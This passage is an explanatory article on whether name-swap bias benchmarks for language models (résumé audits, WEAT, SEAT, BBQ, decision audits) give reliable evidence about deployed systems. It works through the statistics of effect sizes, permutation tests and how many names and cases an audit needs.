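# Can name-based bias benchmarks be trusted to show how deployed AI models behave?

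## What a name-based bias test is and what its score is used to claim

A name-based bias test measures whether a language model's output changes when only a person's name in the input changes. The name suggests a race, gender or other trait without stating it, and researchers attribute any change in output to that trait. Academics use these tests to compare models, and some developers run them before a release. Benchmarks in general also carry legal weight. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on them, including the one for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. So it matters whether a name-based score reflects how a model treats people who apply for a job or use a chatbot, or only how it responds to the test.

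### From one pair of names to a benchmark

A name-swap pair is two prompts that are identical except for the name. One prompt might read, "Emily Walsh has worked as an office clerk for six years and has applied to be office manager. Should the company offer an interview? Answer yes or no." The other replaces Emily Walsh with Lakisha Washington. If a model answers yes for Emily and no for Lakisha, that suggests bias, but it is very weak evidence. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a yes on one run and a no on the next.

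To turn the pair into a benchmark, a researcher makes the prompt a template by replacing the name with a blank. The researcher then lists names to fill the blank, say 20 that most Americans read as white and 20 that they read as Black. With 50 templates about different jobs, the 40 names give 2,000 prompts. Finally, the researcher chooses a scoring rule, such as the share of yes answers for the white-sounding names minus the share for the Black-sounding ones.

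The choice of scoring rule matters because a test can show no gap between groups even when the name changes individual answers. Suppose the researcher sorts the 2,000 prompts into 1,000 pairs, and the model's two answers differ in 40 of them. If 35 of the 40 favour the white-sounding name and 5 favour the Black-sounding one, the gap in yes answers is (35 − 5) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points. If the 40 split evenly, the gap is zero, although the answers still differ in 4% of pairs. The name may not have caused all of those differences, since some answers would differ if the researcher ran an identical prompt twice, so the 4% needs a baseline from repeated runs.

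### The résumé experiment

The design is older than language models. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, a 2004 paper by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, reported a field experiment on employers in Boston and Chicago. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of people, one white and one from a minority, to interview for the same job. Critics objected that no two people match in everything an employer might notice, and that the interviewees knew the purpose of the study, which might have changed how they behaved. The 2004 experiment avoided both problems by using paper résumés with randomly assigned names.

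Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from two job websites, altered them, and sorted them into higher and lower quality. They chose first names from the birth certificates of Massachusetts babies born between 1974 and 1979, picking those most distinctive of white or of Black children. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not associate them with Black people, even though the names were distinctively Black by frequency. Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. For most ads, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one résumé in each pair.

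The team sent 4,870 résumés, half with each kind of name. White-sounding names drew a callback 9.65% of the time and Black-sounding names 6.45%. The difference of 3.2 percentage points, or 50% more callbacks, is about as much as eight extra years of work experience would have added. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names.

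The same data look rather different when counted by employer. Applicants with the two kinds of name fared equally at 88% of the ads, but that includes the 83% of ads that produced no callback for anybody. At the 220 ads where someone did get a call, 111 employers favoured applicants with white-sounding names, 46 favoured those with Black-sounding names and 63 treated them alike.

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged the limits of their study. They measured callbacks and could not convert the gap in callbacks into a gap in hiring or wages. They varied the "racial soundingness" of names, not race itself, and some employers may not have noticed the name. The result also does not represent the average Black applicant, whose name may be less distinctive.

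Still, the experiment's great strength was that Bertrand and Mullainathan directly tested what they wanted to know about. Employers with actual vacancies read those résumés in the ordinary course of hiring. Researchers who adapted the design to language models gained a good deal of control, since they can give a model exactly the same text a thousand times and change only the name, whereas each employer saw a few different résumés once. However, these researchers often tested the models without an actual job to fill.

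### The tests in use

The name swap now appears in several kinds of test, which differ mainly in what the researcher records.

The oldest kind of name-based bias test measures word associations rather than decisions made by the model. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) works on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. Words with similar meanings have similar lists. A researcher compares two sets of names by how close their lists are to the lists for two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, and the result is an association score. Some of the names in the 2017 WEAT paper came from the résumé experiment.

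Other researchers put the names into sentences. The Equity Evaluation Corpus uses short templates such as "___ feels angry", where the blank is filled with a name typical of Black or white Americans or with another word for a person. Researchers check whether a program that rates the emotion in a text rates the versions with Black and white names differently. In the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, each item describes two people and ends with a question about one of them, and many items leave out the information needed to answer it. A model gets a high bias score if it tends to choose the stereotyped person when it answers wrongly. Only some BBQ items use names to indicate the trait being tested, while others state the trait outright.

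In a decision audit, the model judges applications or cases. In Anthropic's Discrim-Eval, the model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. One version states the person's race and gender, and another suggests them through a name. Résumé audits follow Bertrand and Mullainathan more closely, with the model scoring, ranking or shortlisting job applications that are identical except for the name.

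In chat tests, the name belongs to the user. The researcher compares a chatbot's replies to the same request from a user named Ashley and a user named Anthony. The chatbot has the name from its memory or from earlier in the conversation. OpenAI calls the property being tested first-person fairness, because the bias might harm the user making the request.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed collections of this sort in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*. They note that templates give researchers precise control over the wording and the demographic terms but leave out much of the variety of ordinary language. They add that most fairness datasets are in English only. This limits name-based tests, because a name that clearly indicates race to a reader in Chicago may indicate nothing, or something else, to a reader in Lagos or Marseille.

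### What developers reported in 2026

In 2026, at least two large developers still reported tests from these families in the system cards they publish with new models. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 lists a first-person fairness evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives BBQ results for Mythos 5.1. The two are a single model released with two levels of safeguards. On questions that lacked the necessary information, the model correctly answered "unknown" 100.0% of the time, after rounding, and its bias score was 0.03%. On questions that supplied the information, it was right 89.9% of the time, with a bias score of −0.91%. The negative score means that the model was slightly more likely to answer "unknown" when the right answer confirmed a stereotype than when it contradicted one.

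These figures are hard to use as evidence about names because they pool age, race, gender, disability, socioeconomic status and other attributes. The sample question in the card is about a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old. The bias score is also hard to interpret when a model makes almost no errors, because it measures the direction in which errors lean. A score of 0.03% on those questions may mean that the model lacks bias, or that the questions have become too easy to reveal any.

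### Three claims of rising strength

People use scores like these to support claims that differ a lot in strength. For the office clerk they would run as follows:

- The model holds an association. In its embeddings or word probabilities, Emily lies closer than Lakisha to words such as "competent".
- The model treats names differently in this test. With these templates and these names, it answers yes more often for Emily.
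- The deployed system treats people differently. Applicants with names like Lakisha's get fewer interviews from employers who use a hiring product that runs on the model.

A model could hold the association but give it no weight when judging an application. It could also favour Emily in a bare yes-or-no test but have no chance to do so in a hiring product that removes names before the model reads the application. The test can equally miss unfair treatment. A model that shows no gap when names are swapped might still disadvantage Black applicants in use, because it responds to their postcodes or colleges, or because recruiters pick selectively from its shortlist. A score on a name-based test, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of how a deployed model treats applicants until someone shows how the test relates to that use.

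### Reliability and construct validity

A score is reliable if it stays the same when someone repeats the measurement with equivalent names, wordings or runs. Suppose Emily and Lakisha produce a gap of 3 points, and another pair of names from the same lists produces a gap of 1 point in the opposite direction. A researcher who published only the 3-point gap would be reporting a result that depends on which names happened to be chosen.

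Construct validity is whether a score measures what its users take it to measure. A gap could repeat perfectly and still come from something other than race, such as the social class that a name suggests or how rarely the name occurs in the model's training text. Reliability is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 100 publications critical of AI benchmarks, list problems with construct validity among the systemic flaws in benchmarking. They also criticize one-time testing of text models that does not account for how a model interacts with people and other software.

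Whether a benchmark is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. The score from a well-made decision audit with many names and wordings may be a valid measure of how a model treats names in prompts of that kind, but a poor measure of what happens to job applicants.

### The model and the deployed system

A deployed system includes the model, its memory, tools and filters, the surrounding software, the human users, and a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the conversation. Researchers commonly test the model with fewer of these components. They send prompts through the developer interface (API), which lets a program call the model directly, and they often add no system prompt.

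How much a model's behaviour differs between bare testing and a deployed product depends on the behaviour, as Anthropic found in tests unrelated to names. It tested the same underlying model, Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations through the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai, the company's chat site. When the conversations were about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API and 94% on claude.ai, with margins of error of 14 and 7 points, too small to explain the gap. When they were about elections, the figures were 90% and 88%. A result from the bare model can thus be badly off or about right as a guide to the product, and the bare result alone is not enough to tell which. Safeguards can also change which model replies, because in some cases a filter that blocks a request to Fable 5.1 passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

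Anthropic tests political even-handedness both without a system prompt and on claude.ai, to show the baseline next to the behaviour that consumers will encounter. It ran BBQ only without the system prompt, so a reader of the card cannot make the same comparison for demographic bias.

Some of this is unavoidable, since a developer cannot test uses that nobody has thought of yet. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) starts from that difficulty and recommends that providers and deployers prioritize gathering information for later decisions in context over enforcing particular fairness outcomes. For name-based tests, this seems to leave much of the testing to the buyer. An employer with a new screening tool would have to run it with its own job ads and instructions, swap the applicants' names, and compare who gets an interview.

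## How association scores are calculated and why short name lists distort them

The weakest of the three claims about the office clerk was that a model associates names with other words. Researchers usually support it with an association score, most often WEAT. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that times how fast people pair words. People pair flowers with pleasant words faster than insects with pleasant words, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a difference in association. WEAT uses the closeness of embeddings instead of speed.

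### The calculation

An embedding is a word's list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in space. The cosine similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, for the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

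The association of one name, w, with two sets of attribute words, A and B, is a difference between two averages:

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

If Emily has a mean cosine of 0.110 with the pleasant words and 0.100 with the unpleasant ones, the association is 0.010. The effect size d then compares two sets of names, X and Y:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

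Suppose the two names in X have associations of 0.010 and 0.008, and the two in Y have 0.002 and 0.000. The group means are 0.009 and 0.001, a gap of 0.008. The standard deviation of the four numbers is about 0.0041, and dividing the gap by it gives a d of about 1.94.

That is close to the maximum of 2. The score has a maximum because the standard deviation is calculated across both groups, so it grows with the gap between their averages. With groups of equal size, the squared standard deviation equals the average variance inside the groups plus the square of half the gap. If all the names in each group had identical associations, the standard deviation would be half the gap, and d would be exactly 2. The more familiar Cohen's d divides only by the spread inside the groups, so it has no maximum, and it would be 8 for these four names.

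The last step is a permutation test, which checks whether the grouping of the names matters. The researcher pools the names, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculates the gap each time. The p-value is the share of splits with a gap at least as large as the real one. With two names per group, there are only six splits, and the real split is one of them, so p cannot fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the gap is. With four names per group, there are 70 splits, and p can go as low as 0.014.

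| Associations in X | Associations in Y | Gap | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010, 0.008 | 0.002, 0.000 | 0.008 | 1.94 | 1/6 |
| 0.100, 0.080 | 0.020, 0.000 | 0.080 | 1.94 | 1/6 |
| 0.100, 0.020 | 0.040, 0.000 | 0.040 | 1.07 | 2/6 |
| 0.010, 0.000 | 0.008, 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 4/6 |

In the second row, every association is ten times as large as in the first. The gap and the standard deviation both grow tenfold, so d stays the same. In the third row, the gap is five times as large as in the first, but d is only a little more than half as large because the associations vary more within each group of names. So d measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how strong the association is.

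Two details of the software change the numbers. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original code used the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of names. That lowers the score from 1.94 to 1.68. The code also drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to the results and took p from the curve's tail. For the four names, this method would give a p of about 0.046, which many researchers would call significant, while an exact count of the splits gives 0.17. May and colleagues count all the splits, including the real one, when there are 100,000 or fewer.

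### The 2017 results

Caliskan and colleagues mainly used GloVe, a set of embeddings with 300 numbers per word, built from 840 billion words of web text. For their main race test, they began with 50 white-sounding and 50 Black-sounding names from an earlier psychology study. They dropped 18 Black-sounding names that were too rare in the web text and deleted 18 white-sounding names at random. That left 32 names per group, including Adam and Katie in one and Jamel and Latisha in the other. The test compared each name with 25 pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", and 25 unpleasant ones, such as "abuse" and "murder", then combined the 3,200 cosines into a single effect size (d) of 1.41. The white-sounding names were closer to the pleasant words, with a p-value of about one in 100 million.

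Repeating the test with names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, 16 per group, gave a d of 1.50. A shorter set of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words gave 1.28. With only eight names per gender, male names were more strongly associated with career words, relative to family words, than female names were (d = 1.81).

Caliskan and colleagues also reran every test on word2vec embeddings built from about 100 billion words of Google News. The gender result held, at 1.89. With the new text and method, the racial associations kept their direction but shrank. The main race result fell from 1.41 to 0.58, and the two résumé-name results fell to 1.24 and 0.72. A test in which young people's names had scored as more pleasant than old people's went from 1.21 to −0.08. Caliskan and colleagues describe the two sets of results as substantially similar and, apart from the age test, the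 effects as large, but 0.58 is a medium effect by the convention they cite.

These numbers are also easy to overinterpret. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a 2016 draft of the paper by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, treated a name's closeness to pleasant words as a stand-in for an interview invitation. The published version drops that step and offers the result as support for the idea that implicit bias helps explain what employers did. Both versions warn that the test's "subjects" are words, so its p-values and effect sizes do not mean what they would in a study of people.

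### What chance does to a short list

Random grouping alone produces large values of d when there are few names. Across all the ways of splitting N names into two equal groups, the typical (root-mean-square) size of d is 2/√(N − 1), whatever the names' associations are. This formula uses the same standard deviation as the table above.

| Names per group | Possible splits | Lowest possible p | Typical d from random grouping |
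|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00008 | 0.52 |
| 32 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | below 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.25 |

The first row has one word per group, a case in which *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves that the score must mislead. The score d is the raw difference divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so d has to be 2 or −2 (about 1.41 or −1.41 with the sample standard deviation), however small the difference. When the paper compared "dog" with "cat", the raw difference was 0.063 with "masculine" and "feminine" as the attribute words and 0.001 with "womanly" and "manly", but d was 2.0 in both cases.

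Ethayarajh and colleagues call such results highly significant, with p-values of 0.0, but the p-values are that low only because the formula leaves out the actual split of the words. With two words, an exact count cannot give a p-value below 0.5. Caliskan and colleagues never used fewer than six words in a set, so the proof does not overturn their findings. With 32 names per group, a score of 1.41 is more than five times what random grouping typically produces. The Google News score of 0.58 is a little over twice what random grouping typically produces, a much less comfortable margin.

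Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argue that chance is a far bigger problem. They simulated a test with eight words in each of the four sets and drew every cosine from the same normal distribution, so that no bias could exist. One sample, chosen because it was unusual, had a d of 1.27. They report that about 38% of 10,000 new samples had a score at least as extreme.

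The 38% figure does not fit the simulation they describe. With 16 words and no bias, a d of at least 1.27 in either direction should turn up about 1% of the time, and 38% is roughly the rate for a d of at least 0.45. This is consistent with the 2017 results of Caliskan and colleagues, who used lists of the same length and found that words for mathematics were closer to male terms than words for the arts were, with a d of only 1.06 and a p-value of 0.018. The 38% is therefore poor evidence that large WEAT scores are usually noise.

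Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak have a better argument about averaging. Each name's association is an average over the attribute words. The permutation test reshuffles the names but leaves those words fixed, so the p-value doesn't measure how the result would change with other pleasant and unpleasant words. Averaging also hides how much the individual cosines vary. In their unusual sample, the groups' raw cosines differed less than a reader would expect from the 1.27 alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.005 to 0.061 for the first attribute set and included zero for the second.

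They propose modelling each cosine separately, using a Bayesian model that estimates the averages for each word and each category of words together. They also add two control lists, of neutral words and ordinary words about people. When they applied the model to existing lists on race, they found that in GloVe and Google News embeddings the words stereotypically linked to a group were not systematically closer to that group than the words linked to other groups. The race lists contain words such as "black" and "caucasian" instead of personal names, so this does not directly contradict the 2017 result. But it suggests that a test of names should include control words, which WEAT lacks.

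### Attribute words and word frequency

The choice of attribute words can reverse a result. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "door" scored as more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". They chose these words to demonstrate the problem, and single words are unusually easy to manipulate. Longer lists offer some protection, and the finding on race has held up with much longer ones. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) replaced the original attribute words with large published dictionaries of positive and negative emotion words, and white-sounding names were again closer to the positive words. Male and female names showed no clear difference.

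Frequency is a harder problem because longer lists do not remove it. In GloVe and word2vec, frequent words tend to have longer arrows, and the cosine divides by the lengths of both arrows. Suppose the training text links a name equally to "joy" and "agony", so that the sum of products is 4 in both cases. If the name's arrow has length 4, "joy" has length 5 and "agony" has length 4, the cosines are 0.20 and 0.25. The association is −0.05, although the name is neutral. A second neutral name with the same sums but an arrow of length 2 gets −0.10, so the two names differ in "pleasantness" only because their arrows differ in length.

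Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, in embeddings that perfectly reproduce the statistics of their training text, a neutral word gets an association of zero only if the two attribute words are equally common. "Man" and "woman" are almost equally common, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, object that nobody has shown how far the information in a vector's length, which the cosine ignores, affects fairness in use. They add that some applications, such as grouping similar documents, rely on the cosine directly. That is a fair defence of the cosine for products that use it, but a score produced by word frequency is still not evidence of a racial attitude.

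Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) found such a mix-up in real data, in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-Black Bias across Regions – but Only via Name Frequency*. They calculated WEAT scores from geotagged social media posts for metropolitan areas in the United States. Areas whose scores were more anti-Black also had more racial animus on several independent measures, even after controls for social and demographic differences. The frequency of Black names relative to white names in the posts explained all of these correlations, so they do not show that WEAT is valid. Embeddings tend to place rare words near negative words and frequent words near positive ones. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare in the posts, so the score turns anti-Black regardless of what people there write about Black people.

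The same mechanism may account for part of the 2017 race result. Caliskan and colleagues removed the Black-sounding names that were too rare to use, but they did not match the rest by frequency to the white-sounding names. It is unclear how much of the 1.41 would remain if the names were matched.

### Names in sentences

WEAT needs one fixed embedding per word. Models such as ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, compute a new embedding for a word in every sentence, so a name has no single embedding to measure. May and colleagues adapted the test by placing the words in bland templates, such as "This is Katie." and "Jamel is here.", and comparing embeddings of the whole sentences. They called this the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) and ran it on seven models.

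The simplest of the seven models averages the GloVe embeddings of the words in a sentence. It reproduced the 2017 race score of 1.41 for bare names but scored 0.52 for the same names in sentences. The added words probably increased the spread among the sentences, which is the denominator of d. Among the newer models, the scores for bare names and for sentences were −0.11 and 0.05 for BERT, −0.40 and −0.38 for ELMo, and 0.60 and 0.19 for the first GPT.

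Sentences tended to give smaller effects than single words, but the effects were more statistically significant. One likely reason is that the significance test shuffles sentences rather than names. In the race test, each name fills eight templates, so Adam counts as eight data points, which lowers the p-value without adding any names.

May and colleagues reject the literal reading of the scores, that BERT and ELMo have little or no racial bias, because the results were erratic. Three of the tests measure the same racial association with lists of different lengths. For ELMo, the sentence versions of these tests had p-values of 1, 0.97 and 0.0001. The shortest lists gave the smallest p-value, which is the opposite of what should happen if all the lists measure the same thing. May and colleagues conclude that ELMo may not represent "African American names" or "pleasant words" as coherent groups,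 and that the cosine may be the wrong measure for such models. They think SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that a model has none.

### Comparing one score with another

Schröder and colleagues worked out mathematically which comparisons between scores are valid. The association of a single word, s, is zero exactly when the word is equally similar to both attribute sets. Its upper limit, however, depends on the attribute words. If "he" and "she" point in almost the same direction in some embedding, no word can be much closer to one than to the other. An association of 0.05 might therefore be near the limit in that embedding but small in another.

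The score d, by contrast, has the same limits in every embedding, given lists of the same length, but a zero does not necessarily mean that associations are absent, because both groups can lean equally in the same direction. That matters in a test of occupations, where "engineer" and "secretary" might both lean towards "he". It matters less for names, because if white-sounding and Black-sounding names are equally close to pleasant words, there is no racial gap.

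A score can also be zero because differences within a group cancel out, as in the last row of the first table. This is a real risk with names. If Black women's names leaned towards pleasant words and Black men's names towards unpleasant ones, the race score could be near zero.

A developer therefore cannot use d to rank models or to show that retraining has halved a bias. A model with a d of 1.07 may have a larger raw gap than one with a d of 1.94. Schröder and colleagues still regard a high d as a sure sign of bias. That claim seems too strong for a test that uses only a few names, or names of unequal frequency.

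*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) draws a stronger conclusion from low scores. Its method searches an embedding for biases automatically instead of testing one that a researcher has specified, and the paper treats finding none as evidence that biases are absent. That inference is more reasonable for a broad search than for a single test, but the search can only cover the names and words in the embedding.

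### WEAT as a description of text

The score is still useful for describing the text an embedding was trained on. Caliskan and colleagues showed this with a related measure that gives each word its own score. They took 50 names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Jamie, and compared each name's closeness to female words with the share of people with that name who were women in the 1990 US census. The correlation was 0.84. This test had many names and an outside record to check them against, which most tests of pleasantness lack.

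A careful WEAT could support the claim that, in a particular collection of web pages, names like Emily appear in contexts more similar to those of pleasant words than names like Lakisha do. To make that claim convincing, a researcher would publish the name lists and the raw gap alongside d, match the names on frequency, and repeat the test with other attribute words. The test would still not show whether a model built on the text treats the two applicants differently.

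Historians and social scientists may have more use for such descriptions than people who audit AI products. Caliskan and colleagues suggest applying WEAT to the writings of past populations, who cannot take a psychological test. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a method for tracing a measured bias to its sources in the training text. The automatic search can also find associations that nobody thought to test. This is one argument for automation, since an American expert might never think to check Indian surnames for associations with caste. The search used first names from US Social Security records, and crowd workers judged the biases it found to be largely consistent with human stereotypes.

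## How many names and cases a reliable effect size needs

Short name lists limit decision audits as well as WEAT's p-values. A researcher can collect thousands of responses by putting a few names through thousands of prompts, but all the responses for one name share whatever is peculiar to that name, so they are not independent observations about a racial group.

### Five names and 5,000 responses

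Suppose an audit of the office-clerk decision uses five white-sounding and five Black-sounding names and collects 1,000 responses for each name, or 5,000 per group. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and about half the responses are yes, individual responses have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Suppose also that yes rates vary among names within a group for reasons unrelated to race, with a standard deviation of 0.10. For example, Emily might get a yes 60% of the time and Anne 50%.

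The standard error of the gap is the typical size of its chance error. A researcher who ignores the names and treats the responses as independent would calculate it as

√(0.5²/5,000 + 0.5²/5,000) = 0.01

Counting the names adds a term for each group:

√(0.10²/5 + 0.10²/5 + 0.5²/5,000 + 0.5²/5,000) ≈ 0.064

The second figure is how much the gap would typically vary if the researcher repeated the audit with new names. If race made no difference, a researcher who used 0.01 instead would still report a significant gap about three times in four, rather than the one time in twenty expected of a 5% test. The 5,000 responses in each group provide about as much information as 127 responses, each about a different name.

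Collecting more responses barely reduces the true standard error, because it shrinks only the last two terms. With unlimited responses, the true standard error would still be 0.063. The naive standard error would keep falling, so false positives would become more common, occurring more than nine times in ten at 50,000 responses per group. Using 50 names per group cuts the part due to names to 0.02 and the whole standard error to 0.022. Even 500 responses per group, ten for each of 50 names, give a standard error of 0.037, lower than 5,000 responses about five names would give.

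How much the number of names matters depends on how much the effect really differs from name to name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, estimated a standard deviation between names of only 0.004 on a standardized scale, and at that level five names would do almost as well as fifty. A researcher can't know how large this variation is without measuring it.

### Names as a sample

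Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when the psycholinguist Herbert Clark criticized studies that tested a few words and drew conclusions about language in general. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the mistake with an imaginary study in which a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Those six words support the more interesting claim, that the region responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs, only if the analysis allows for differences between words. Of 100 randomly chosen brain-imaging experiments, 63 needed such an analysis, and Westfall and colleagues knew of no primary study in their field that had used the appropriate one.

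*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) proposes, as a remedy, treating both the participants and the stimuli as samples. Its examples include experiments on implicit attitudes that show people pictures of particular Black and white individuals, a design close to a name test. An audit of a single language model has no sample of participants, and it is easy to mistake repeated responses for one. *A validity-guided workflow*, a 2025 guide to language-model research in psychology, calls it pseudoreplication to analyze individual responses as if they were independent participants.

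The smaller standard error, 0.01, is defensible. It is the right figure if the claim concerns only the ten names in the audit, because they are then not a sample from a wider set. A developer checking whether an update changed a model's answers about those names can reasonably treat them as fixed. Auditors also seldom pick names at random. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose unusually distinctive ones, so it is unclear what population a larger standard error would refer to.

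The last objection is fair, but it is a reason to narrow the claim, not to report a smaller error. The 0.064 covers other names the researcher could have picked by the same rule, but not less distinctive ones. A researcher who treats the names as fixed should report a gap between five particular names and five others, which is much narrower than what most readers will take "racial bias" to mean.

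### Names, cases and runs in one model

A mixed-effects model separates the sources of variation. In an audit where every name appears in every case, meaning every template or résumé, it describes each score as a sum:

score = average + group gap + name + case + the case's own gap + residual

The group gap is a fixed effect, the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. The name and case terms are random effects, which means the statistical model treats the names and cases as draws from larger sets and estimates how much results vary across each. The residual is the remaining variation, including the randomness of individual runs.

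Names and cases affect the precision differently, for a reason that Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out in general form. Each name belongs to only one group, so its peculiarities go straight into the gap. Each case appears with both groups, so a strong résumé raises both averages and drops out of the difference. What remains is variation in the gap itself, since a model might favour Emily for office manager but not for nurse. The standard error is the square root of

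2 × (SD between names)² / names per group + (SD of the gap between cases)² / cases + 2 × (residual SD)² / responses per group

Suppose the gap varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.10 and the audit has 50 names per group but only 12 cases. The three terms are 0.0004, 0.0008 and 0.0001, and the standard error is 0.037. The cases now limit precision more than the names do, so the researcher should write more cases. Some analysts let the average score vary between cases in their models but not the gap. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) warn that this kind of omission can inflate false positives catastrophically.

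Separating run-to-run randomness from the rest of the residual requires running each identical prompt at least twice. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentFairBench* that this randomness varies widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B, with the sampling temperature set to zero to remove deliberate randomness, returned the same score on 97% of repeated prompts, and Claude Haiku did so on 35%. Rerunning one prompt a thousand times on Llama would give nearly identical responses, so a large number of useful responses has to come from new names and cases.

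A simpler method is to average the responses for each name and compare the averages. If every name has the same number of responses, this gives the same standard error as a model with only a name term, but it hides differences between cases. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, averaged to one value per entity before testing for significance. Their audit has 1.9 billion data points, but these cover 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries and territories.

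Neither method makes a very short list reliable, because ten names also give a poor estimate of how much results vary from name to name. If the standard deviation across five names per group is 0.10, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.19. Recent audits differ widely in how many names they use. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used six first names for each of three ethnic groups, three male and three female. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each combination of race and gender.

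### How much larger WinoBias would have to be

The number of cases matters even in a benchmark without names. WinoBias has 3,160 sentences that test whether a program links a pronoun to the right person, for example whether it assumes a doctor is "he". *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) calculates how many such sentences a researcher needs before a gap in accuracy counts as evidence of bias.

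The calculation uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits the chance that the average of independent values falls far from the true average. The limit depends on how many values there are, how much they vary and how extreme a single value can be. For 95% confidence, a largest possible error cost of 1 and equal numbers of stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences, the required number is

n > (2σ² + 4δ/3) × ln 40 / δ²

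where δ is the observed gap and σ² is the variance of the individual sentences' contributions to it. Ethayarajh took a system that is 5 percentage points more accurate on stereotypical sentences and assumed the highest possible variance, σ² = 4. The formula then requires more than 11,903 sentences, about 3.8 times as many as WinoBias has. With WinoBias itself, only a gap of at least 9.75 points would be enough.

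The 3.8 figure is too pessimistic because it assumes a variance of 4, which arises only if the system gets every sentence wrong, and then there can be no gap. For a system that errs on 10% of sentences, the same formula requires about 1,300 sentences, and an ordinary comparison of two proportions requires at most about 1,540 at any error rate. In Ethayarajh's own check on a language-inference dataset, the 95% intervals contained the true difference every time, even with samples of only 100, so they were wider than necessary.

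WinoBias may therefore be big enough to establish a 5-point gap if its sentences are independent. All these calculations assume independence, which a dataset lacks when it fills a few templates with a few names. Ethayarajh is still right that, more generally, a small sample can show a gap by chance or show none when the system is biased.

### Six groups compared with two runs

Many audits compare more than two groups, which can lead to a different error. AgentFairBench contains synthetic cases in hiring, lending and emergency triage. It has five names for each combination of white, Black or Hispanic with male or female, and each case appears with six names, one from each combination. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues measured the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores and divided it by the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The ratio was about 2.4, which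 they interpreted as substantial disparity. They later proved that a ratio of about 2.25 would be expected even with no disparity.

Dice show why. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1, although all the dice are fair. For k independent scores from a distribution F, the highest exceeds a value x with probability 1 − F(x)ᵏ, and the lowest exceeds it with probability (1 − F(x))ᵏ. Subtracting the second from the first and adding up over all values of x gives the expected spread:

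E[spread of k scores] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

Adding a score can only widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores or leave it unchanged. With normally distributed noise, the expected gap is 2.534 standard deviations for six scores, which is 2.25 times the 1.128 expected for two. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If each answer has a 10% chance of being yes, six answers are 2.6 times as likely as two to include both a yes and a no.

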